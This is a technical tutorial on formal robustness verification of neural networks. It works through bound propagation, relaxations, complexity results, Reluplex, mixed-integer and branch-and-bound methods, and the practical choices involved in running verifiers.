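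Analysers can also keep zonotopes small by merging or dropping generators, which loses some precision. Müller and colleagues designed a variant whose size stays constant however many layers it passes through. Other methods take longer but produce tighter shapes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes constrained zonotopes, which add the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each unstable neuron. These inequalities cut the parallelogram down to the triangle, but the analyser then needs the linear-program solver again. The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues also cites a constrained domain named CLAD.

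### A negative bound is not a counterexample

All three enclosures give the example network a negative bound at radius 1, even though the network is robust there. A negative bound means only that the enclosure contains a point with a negative margin. For boxes, that point is h1 = h2 = 2, which no input produces. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a positive bound as a guarantee and a negative one as inconclusive. A verifier with no other evidence should report "unknown".

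The size of the bound doesn't show whether the network is robust either. Lowering class A's score from 2.5 to 1.99 makes the network non-robust and reduces the linear bound from −0.5 to −1.01, but the box bound for the original, robust network was even lower.

Even when the bound fails to prove robustness, the place where it is lowest suggests a possible counterexample. The expression 0.5 − x1 is smallest on the edge x1 = 1, so (1, 0) is a natural input to try. The original network has a margin of 0.5 there, which means the failure was an artefact of the enclosure. In the altered network, the same calculation leads to the same edge, where the margin is −0.01. This is a genuine counterexample that projected gradient descent misses when it starts from the original input. Meng and colleagues describe the general strategy, taken from program verification, of checking a suspected counterexample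 on the real system and, if it is false, refining the approximation and trying again. Branch and bound refines by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately.

### From AI2 to ResNet50

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues introduced AI2, the first analyser to apply abstract interpretation to realistic networks. It used zonotopes and treated a ReLU like an "if" statement in a program, analysing the positive and negative branches separately and then enclosing both results in one shape. Gehr and colleagues tested it on 20 networks and found it far faster than the symbolic tools of the time, which often took hours on simple fully connected networks.

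Later that year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), by Gagandeep Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presented DeepZ, which introduced the parallelogram rule. DeepZ verified 97% of the test images at a radius of 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds per image on average. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), by many of the same researchers, presented DeepPoly, which combined floating-point polyhedra with intervals. DeepPoly gave more precise results than DeepZ and produced the first proofs of robustness to image rotation, by dividing the range of angles into small pieces and analysing each.

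More recent progress has come partly from software engineering. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) observed in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* that analysers repeat a lot of bookkeeping. The network's architecture determines which coefficients are zero and which blocks of numbers need multiplying, regardless of the weights or the image. Their system, Scepter, does this bookkeeping once per architecture and generates a program that does only the arithmetic. The bounds are the same as before, apart from rounding.

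Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α-CROWN, on the networks that both could handle. It also completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, an image classifier with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network completed by any competing DeepPoly implementation had about 968,000 neurons. Completing the analysis produces sound bounds, but on networks this deep they can easily be too loose to prove anything. A smaller result is more persuasive for verification. When the researchers used each tool in the same input-splitting procedure, with 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA timed out.

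### The convex relaxation barrier

Faster software does not tighten the enclosures. Keeping all three sides of the triangle for every neuron and solving the linear program takes more computation and does not improve the bound on the example network. At the input (1, 0), both z1 and z2 equal 1, and the triangle for each neuron allows any output from 1 to 1.5. Setting h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and gives a sum of 3. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of a single ReLU on this interval, so no convex method that treats the neurons one at a time can improve on the bound of −0.5.

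In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in practice. They first showed that most of the fast methods then in use, including DeepPoly and CROWN, approximated the same linear program. Weak results could have come either from the approximation, in which case solving the linear program exactly would help, or from triangles that were too loose.

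To find out, they solved the program exactly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including separate linear programs to tighten the bounds of the hidden neurons. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. They then compared the radii at which the exact solutions could prove robustness with the radii at which PGD found counterexamples. Nobody knows whether the network is robust at radii between the two, and the exact solutions did not narrow this range significantly compared with the fast methods. This held for both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained to be robust.

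The result applies to one class of methods, and researchers can get around it in several ways. A verifier can split the problem into cases, or researchers can train networks on which the triangle relaxations are tight. A relaxation can also give better bounds if it covers several neurons at once or uses nonlinear constraints.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The example shows how much a joint relaxation can gain. The pair (z1, z2) lies in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At those corners h1 + h2 equals 2, 2, 0 and 0, which is exactly 1 + 0.5·(z1 + z2). Because h1 + h2 is a convex function of z1 and z2, a linear expression that matches it at the corners lies on or above it everywhere in between. So

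h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + 0.5·(z1 + z2) = 1 + x1.

Adding the two separate upper lines gave 2 + x1. The joint constraint is tighter by 1. It raises the bound on the margin to the exact value of 0.5 and proves robustness at every radius below 1.25.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Gagandeep Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which picks groups of k neurons in a layer, bounds their inputs jointly, and computes the convex region that contains all their outputs. The amount of computation rises steeply with k, since k unstable neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of positive and negative inputs. The number of possible groups is also a problem, since a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

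*PRIMA* (2022), by Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, replaced the exact convex regions with approximations that are much faster to compute, so it could use many more overlapping groups. It verified up to 20% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34% more on networks with tanh activations.

Even so, joint constraints add a lot of running time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes to compute them for only a few neurons and use single-neuron bounds for the rest. It selects those few neurons with the heuristics that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split, since these are already designed to find neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose.

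### Semidefinite relaxations

A different way past the barrier starts from an exact description of the ReLU that uses a product. The output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0.

The last equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Products make the problem hard to solve, so Boyer and colleagues, following earlier work, collect them in a matrix P with one entry for the product of each pair of variables. A matrix of true products has rank one. The relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that solvers can handle. Because P has entries for pairs of different neurons, the relaxation constrains those neurons jointly.

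For the example network, the effect can be worked out by hand. The equation y·(y − z) = 0 means that y is at most z/2 + |z|/2. Adding this up for the two neurons gives

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

On the square of radius 1, z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 4, so |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2√2. Therefore h1 + h2 is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound. The margin is at least about 0.09, so the relaxation proves the property at radius 1, where every single-neuron method fails. It can prove the property up to a radius of about 1.035, though the true limit is 1.25.

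Chiu and colleagues describe these relaxations as prohibitively slow for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware, while linear bounds scale to millions of neurons. The usual formulation also needs a separate problem for each rival class, which would mean 999 problems per image on the 1,000-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Boyer and colleagues combine these into one problem by adding a variable for each rival class that marks whether it is the most dangerous, and requiring that exactly one be marked. They also remove stable neurons from the problem. The relaxation still becomes looser as networks get deeper.

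SDP-CROWN (2025) uses semidefinite reasoning only to derive tighter linear bounds for each layer, then back-substitutes them as CROWN does. It is designed for L2 perturbations, for which interval bounds are especially loose because the corners of a box lie far outside the ball it encloses. SDP-CROWN requires its ReLU bounds to hold only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid, which excludes the corners.

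But the ellipsoid's axes have to line up with the neurons, and multiplying by a weight matrix generally tilts it. Enclosing a narrow, tilted ellipsoid in an aligned one can add a lot of empty space. The 2026 version by Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted shape as an extra constraint and lets the slopes vary freely. Doing this directly would require solving a large semidefinite problem at every step, so they replace the matrix condition with a stricter one that a program can check by adding up the entries in each row. The stricter condition makes the bound somewhat less precise but keeps it sound.

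Their results show the percentage of images verified on three convolutional networks. The last column gives the percentage on which the PGD attack failed, which no sound verifier can exceed.

| Network and L2 radius | Multiplied layer constants | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 version | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 77% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
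| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

The "multiplied layer constants" column gives results for a very simple method, which calculates the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplies these factors together. It does nearly as well as SDP-CROWN on ConvLarge, whose training deliberately kept the factors small. The original SDP-CROWN's large lead over α-CROWN on such networks is therefore little evidence of how it performs on other networks, and the other two rows support this conclusion.

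The 2026 version makes its largest gains on those two networks, which had no such training. On the CIFAR-10 network, this version took about 25 seconds per image, compared with 8 for SDP-CROWN and 2.5 for α-CROWN. Adding branch and bound raised the verified share from 39.5% to 49% and the average time to 49 seconds. That left 14.5% of the images neither verified nor broken.

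## Deciding the property exactly for ReLU networks

When a bound is inconclusive, a complete verifier has to examine the cases that the enclosures skip. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns zero. Once the verifier fixes every unstable neuron as one or the other, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find the smallest margin among the inputs that fit those choices. But each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. Thirty of them give about a billion cases, and 300, the number of ReLUs in each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact methods are therefore practical only when they can settle large groups of cases at once.

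### Building logic out of ReLUs

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues explains why no method is likely to avoid this growth on every network. It translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network can do the logic:

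- Negation: 1 − x.
- A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 0 if all three literals are 0, and exactly 1 otherwise, however many of them are 1.
- The whole formula: add up the outputs of the n clauses. The sum is n only if every clause is satisfied.

The property "the sum is always below n" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast exact verifier would quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time.

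The inputs to a real network are not restricted to 0 and 1, and the original proof contains a mistake in how it handles this. For each input x, it adds the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and requires it to be at most ε, which is meant to keep x close to 0 or 1. But x = 0.5 also meets the requirement, because both terms are zero there. If every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every formula appears satisfiable. The expression ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) does work, because it equals the distance from x to 0.5, which reaches 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1.

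Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired this step and a gap in the other half of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues offered the counterexample itself as evidence that a computer can check. But a real number can have endlessly many digits, and they gave no limit on its length. The extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), points out that without such a limit, guessing an input isn't even a workable procedure. The repair supplies a polynomial limit. (One can also offer the list of active neurons as evidence, since linear programming then finds a suitable input.)

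Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The complementary problem, proving that none exists, is coNP-complete. Verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with one layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved it for a single hidden layer with a single output.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves that exact verification remains hard in the worst case when small random noise is added to a network's weights and biases. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose largest output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together. It uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, and telling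 these two kinds apart is NP-hard. The gap between the largest outputs in the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m, so noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight and bias changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. The theorem concerns worst-case networks and does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

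### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. For finer estimates, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) of 1999, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day, presenting a result that an internal Claude model found and that was formalised in the proof language Lean. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

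Verification is still NP-complete, since that result never depended on ETH, and Soltanalian's theorem also still holds. The new algorithms don't make any verifier faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of that general design gains anything on 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

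One verification result in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) did lose its support. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, and the simplest exact method checks the regions one by one. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues used ETH to show that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to d, which would make this enumeration "essentially optimal". That conclusion now lacks a proof, though nobody has found a faster algorithm.

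Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker result that still holds, which is that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. Unless the standard complexity assumption FPT ≠ W[1] is false, no algorithm can have a running time that is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. It may also be possible to recover the stronger bound. As Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains, Szeider has proposed a new hypothesis that still rules out finding k mutually connected vertices in an n-vertex graph with an exponent of n that grows more slowly than k. The proof by Froese and colleagues starts from a version of that graph problem and keeps d proportional to k, so the new hypothesis should restore their bound. Brunner and colleagues show that many other ETH-based bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a hypothesis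 from 1990.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented alongside their hardness proof, delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and repeatedly corrects one that is out of bounds, while keeping all the linear equations satisfied. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input z and one for its output h. It lets h differ from ReLU(z) and repairs the mismatch later. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing its mismatch five times.

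Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It also raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 to keep the equations true, although that neuron's input is still 0. It repairs the mismatch by raising the input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5 and the second neuron's input −0.5. The second neuron's output is already zero, as ReLU requires for a negative input, so x = 0.5 meets the condition and Reluplex finds it without splitting.

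Splitting one ReLU can also make others stable, because Reluplex keeps tightening the bounds on its variables. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often made all the others stable. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of choices is impossible. Reluplex then identifies the split that caused the contradiction and may undo several later splits at once.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three and timed out whenever it had to split into cases. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat answered two each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that no solution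 exists.

The proofs took much longer. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It found a counterexample to another property, confirming an error that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs of one network. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

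Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is still in use. It computes the sum of infeasibilities, which is the total amount by which the ReLUs violate their definitions, and can choose which ReLU to split on by estimating each one's effect on that sum.

### Mixed-integer programming

The case distinction can also be written into the constraints and left to a general solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron in the example network, where l = −2 and u = 2, the constraints are

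- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ 2a
- h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints give h = z. If a = 0, the first and third give h = 0. For general bounds l and u, the third constraint is h ≤ u·a and the fourth is h ≤ z − l·(1 − a). This is a "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant M that modellers traditionally use to switch a constraint off.

The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. Adding the third and fourth constraints then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the upper side of the triangle from abstract interpretation. The first bound on the example's margin is therefore −0.5 again. The solver reaches it at the input (1, 0) with a = 0.75 for both neurons. Since 0.75 is not a permitted value, the solver picks one of the neurons, tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, and continues until every case is settled.

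The solver needs tight bounds l and u to work efficiently. If they were set to −100 and 100, the program would still be exact, but its first bound on the margin would be −98.5, and later bounds would remain largely uninformative until the solver had fixed nearly every neuron. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around α-CROWN, uses a mixed-integer encoding for some smaller networks, after computing tight bounds for the hidden neurons with α-CROWN. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks.

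### Branch and bound

Branch and bound follows the same plan but replaces the linear program with a faster method of computing bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the basic algorithm, which keeps a queue of cases and starts with the original problem:

1. Take a case from the queue and compute a lower bound on the margin.
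2. If the bound is positive, the case is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and add two new cases to the queue, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
4. If the queue is empty, the property is verified.

Verifiers also test inputs along the way and can stop as soon as one has a margin of zero or less. If every neuron in a case is fixed and the exact minimum margin is zero or less, the property is false.

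For the example network, where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the linear bounds give the following tree.

| Case | h1 + h2 is at most | Largest value on the square | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 2 + x1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| z1 negative | 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) | 2 | 0.5 |
| z1 non-negative | 1 + 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| z1 non-negative, z2 negative | x1 + x2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| z1 and z2 non-negative | 2·x1 | 2 | 0.5 |

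When z1 is negative, h1 is zero and the remaining error is small enough for the verifier to prove the case without another split. When z1 is non-negative, the bound does not improve. It is weakest at the corner (1, 1), where h2 is zero but its upper line allows 1. Splitting on z2 removes that error. With three leaves, the verifier proves that the margin is at least 0.5, its exact minimum.

The linear bounds are looser than those a linear program could give, so the tree may have more nodes, but a graphics processor (GPU) can compute the bounds for many nodes at once. Most leading tools are based on this combination of splitting and GPU bound propagation. It produced the nearly ten-point gain on the CIFAR-10 network described at the end of the previous section.

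Ren and colleagues recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Their sizes ranged from 163 nodes for one network to 2,535 for another. Splitting usually improves the bound, but it can worsen it because α-CROWN may choose different slopes in the subcase. On four of the networks, the bound got worse in at most 0.3% of steps from a case to one of its subcases, and on the fifth it got worse in 3.4%. A worse bound is still sound, so it only slows verification.

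Because the bounds nearly always improve along a path, a verifier doesn't need to compute a bound after every split. Ren and colleagues fix several neurons at once, check whether that deeper case is proved, and then search backwards for the shallowest proved case on the path, which covers more of the problem. On 500 verification problems, this reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%.

### Multipliers for split constraints

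Fixing a neuron as active replaces its two lines with h = z and adds the constraint z ≥ 0, but ordinary back-substitution ignores that constraint. This did not loosen the bounds in the proved leaves of the tree above, because the worst input in each leaf satisfied the constraints anyway.

For example, the one-input network from the previous section has margin 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, and its true minimum is 0.5. In the case where x ≥ 0, the margin is x + 0.5. If the verifier minimises that expression over the whole interval, it gets −0.5 at x = −1, an input that does not belong to the case, so splitting the neuron has not helped.

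β-CROWN solves this with a multiplier. Take any number β ≥ 0. Since x is non-negative in this case, subtracting βx from the margin can only lower it:

m ≥ x + 0.5 − βx = 0.5 + (1 − β)x.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the whole interval is 0.5 − |1 − β|. This is −0.5 when β = 0, as before, and 0.5, the exact answer, when β = 1. For the case x ≤ 0, the verifier adds βx instead and gets the same result.

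Here the verifier could have cut the interval at zero, but for a neuron deep in a network, z ≥ 0 may describe a complicated region of the input space. β-CROWN attaches a multiplier β to each split neuron, adds or subtracts βz depending on the case, and carries this term back to the inputs with the others. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for good values by gradient ascent while adjusting the slopes α. Akinwande and colleagues identify the technique as Lagrangian relaxation, a standard way of moving constraints into the expression being optimised. It runs well on a GPU because it requires no linear-program solver.

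### Cutting planes

The same technique works for other constraints, such as cutting planes. A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every combination of neuron values the network can produce but excludes some impossible combinations that the relaxation allows. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to any linear inequality of this kind, including those that involve neurons in different layers or the 0-or-1 variables of the mixed-integer encoding. It can take these inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, which routinely generates many of them.

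The joint constraint derived earlier for the example network, h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + 0.5·(z1 + z2), is a cutting plane. With a multiplier of 1, it cancels h1 + h2 from the margin and leaves m ≥ 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5 on the square, so this one cut makes the whole tree unnecessary. Good cuts are harder to find for a large network, and each added cut makes every later bound take longer to compute.

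BICCOS obtains cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved a case in which neurons 3 and 12 are active and neuron 7 is inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, which can be written as

a3 + a12 + (1 − a7) ≤ 2.

This inequality does not help elsewhere in the same tree, because the other branches already exclude the combination. BICCOS therefore tries removing some of the splits and checks whether the bound is still positive. If the case can be proved without the condition on neuron 12, the cut becomes a3 + (1 − a7) ≤ 1. This cut also rules out cases where neuron 12 is inactive, and it can improve bounds in unexplored parts of the tree.

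### Learning clauses from proved cases

NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, is structured as an SMT solver with two main components. A SAT solver represents whether each neuron is active as a Boolean variable and sets these variables to true or false one at a time. The other component computes bounds for the network under those choices. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, the SAT solver treats the choices as a conflict and looks for a smaller set of them that still rules one out.

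If the choices for neurons 3 and 7 are responsible, NeuralSAT records the clause "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active", which is equivalent to the shortened cut above. Once the SAT solver makes neuron 3 active, it infers from this clause that neuron 7 must be active, without computing a bound. In the example network, proving the case where z1 is negative yields the clause "neuron 1 is active". The solver can also jump back over several irrelevant choices, as Reluplex did, or restart with a different order of splits while keeping the clauses it has learned.

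The advantage depends on short clauses. A clause that lists forty neurons excludes only a tiny fraction of the cases, and a search that has split forty times may rarely reach that combination again.

### Clipping the input region

Clip-and-Verify uses the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed to shrink the input region it must search. Without any split, the margin of the example network is at least 0.5 − x1. This bound does not prove the property for the whole square, but it does for every input with x1 below 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore lie in the right-hand quarter of the square, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1, so the verifier can discard the rest.

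On this smaller box, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line for each neuron becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, so

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8.

This is at most 2.4, so the margin is at least 0.1. Clipping proves the property without any splits, although it does not find the exact minimum.

During branch and bound, the split constraints can clip the region too. If a case requires a neuron to be active, the verifier can rule out the parts of the box where a linear upper bound on that neuron's input is negative. It can then shrink the box or use the constraints directly to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons. Either way, tighter l and u give better lines, and some unstable neurons become stable, so they never need splitting.

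### Choosing which neuron to split

A poor split near the top of the tree wastes computation because the verifier then has to do much the same work in both branches. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the main heuristics for choosing splits. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and chooses the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those estimates only to make a shortlist, then computes the bounds that result from each split on the list and picks the best.

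Davis and colleagues look one step further ahead. For each candidate on a shortlist, their method simulates the split and then another split in each branch. This takes much more computation, so they do it only near the top of the tree and switch to a faster heuristic deeper down.

Their scoring favours balanced splits. Marabou scores a split as ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons that become stable in each branch. Stabilising five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while stabilising nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8. Both splits stabilise ten neurons in total, but the lopsided one leaves one branch almost as hard as the original problem.

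The simulated splits can also produce facts that hold for the whole case. If neuron 5 is active both when neuron 2 is active and when it is inactive, then neuron 5 is active throughout the case, and the verifier can fix it as active. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter bounds on a neuron's input can change the chosen slope and so make later bounds looser. The largest gain from lookahead across both verifiers was 57% more problems solved than with the existing heuristics.

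### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also divide the perturbation set into smaller boxes, which give tighter bounds l and u in every layer. Because each part is still a box, the verifier needs no multipliers. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of these boxes at once on a GPU.

For the example network, cutting the square at x1 = 0 proves the left half. The right half still has a bound of about −0.17, so the verifier cuts it again at x1 = 0.5, which proves both parts. The proof uses three boxes, the same number of leaves as before. The order of the cuts matters here as well, because cutting at x2 = 0 first proves neither half.

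Which approach is better usually depends on the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving every side of its input box gives 32 smaller boxes. Doing the same for an MNIST image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Input splitting therefore suits controllers and other networks with few inputs, especially when the input set is large and makes many neurons unstable. Neuron splitting suits image classifiers, where a small radius may leave only some neurons unstable. Input splitting can also be practical for images when the perturbation has few parameters, such as a camera angle, if the verifier splits the parameters instead of the pixels.

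Splitting on neurons always terminates because a ReLU network has finitely many of them, but splitting the input region may not. If the smallest margin is exactly zero and occurs at a single point, no box containing that point gets a positive lower bound, and the verifier may keep dividing boxes without ever testing the point.

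## Running a verifier and reading its results

A verifier that splits the input region may never finish, and even one guaranteed to finish can take days on a single property, so every practical run has a time limit. Measuring a network's certified accuracy requires repeating the run for hundreds or thousands of images. Most are usually easy to settle, and a few hard ones take up most of the computing time, so the usual approach is to try the quickest methods first and use branch and bound only on the images that remain.

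### The order of the steps

For each image:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image. If it picks the wrong class, stop.
2. Attack the image with PGD from several starting points. If the attack finds a counterexample, record the property as falsified and stop.
3. Compute bounds with a fast method such as CROWN. If the lower bound on the margin is positive for every rival class, record the property as verified and stop.
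4. For the remaining rivals, optimise the slopes with α-CROWN.
5. Run branch and bound until it settles the property or the time runs out.

An image the network misclassifies can't count towards certified accuracy, so verifying it would be wasted effort. Checking the network's predictions first also tests the set-up. If a network known to be 85% accurate gets only 30% of the images right, the pixel scale or colour channel order is probably wrong, and any proofs would cover the wrong inputs.

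The attack comes before the bounds because no sound method can verify a false property. Without an attack, branch and bound could use its whole time limit splitting a problem that PGD would have settled almost at once. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes tests of α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks from CIFAR and TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs. For every property the tool falsified, its opening PGD attack found the counterexample before branch and bound began. The attack would do worse on networks like those in SoundnessBench, which are trained to hide counterexamples from PGD.

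The last three steps are ordered by how much computation they need, so researchers who compare many networks sometimes stop early. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) considered it infeasible to run complete verification on every combination of training settings they tried. They used bounds that are quick to compute to guide the search for good settings, and ran complete verification only for the final assessment.

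The example network from the earlier sections needs all five steps at radius 1. PGD finds no counterexample because none exists, and the linear bound stays at −0.5 for every choice of slopes, so the verifier has to use branch and bound to prove robustness.

### Choosing a tool and a machine

The choice of verifier depends first on the network's layers. Of the tools in the 2026 competition, Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, while PyRAT and α,β-CROWN also support recurrent networks and transformers. Licences can matter too, since CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems.

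Users should also check whether a tool's "unsat" answer is a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and optimises from the most extreme ones, and its developer describes the resulting "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Most leading tools use a GPU. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared them with CPU-only tools at equal cost. The GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour to rent, so the GPU tools got about one forty-seventh of the running time. They were still the most cost-efficient in many categories, but some CPU-only tools remained useful. Marabou, for example, solved the most MNIST properties that no other tool could solve.

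Most verifiers have dozens of settings, such as the number of PGD restarts, the number of rounds of slope optimisation, the rule for choosing splits, and the batch size (how many cases the GPU processes at once). König points out that tuning them takes expertise and computing time that many users don't have.

### When the tool returns no answer

König also tested verifiers with their default settings. The study ran eight complete verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the research literature, with 100 images per network and an hour per property. The main results are for a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. Some of the tools, including α,β-CROWN, have changed a lot since, so the scores are out of date, but the ways the tools failed are still instructive.

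Many runs failed before verification began. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, each of the five CPU-only tools returned an error other than a timeout or lack of memory on at least 1,400 of 2,500 properties, mostly because of the network's structure. All the networks were in the ONNX format, which all five tools should in principle accept. Neurify rejected many MNIST networks because their image inputs had three dimensions and it required two or four. Rewriting the network file can solve such problems, but the user must then check that the rewritten network computes the same function as the deployed one.

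Running out of memory is also common. With a 3 GB limit, the tool nnenum ran out on 746 of 2,500 MNIST properties. When König raised the limit to 30 GB, nnenum solved few of these and mostly ran out of time. On a GPU, a smaller batch size saves memory but slows the run. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* names memory as one of the main obstacles to verifying large networks, and proposes splitting the problem into a sequence of smaller ones that an existing verifier can handle.

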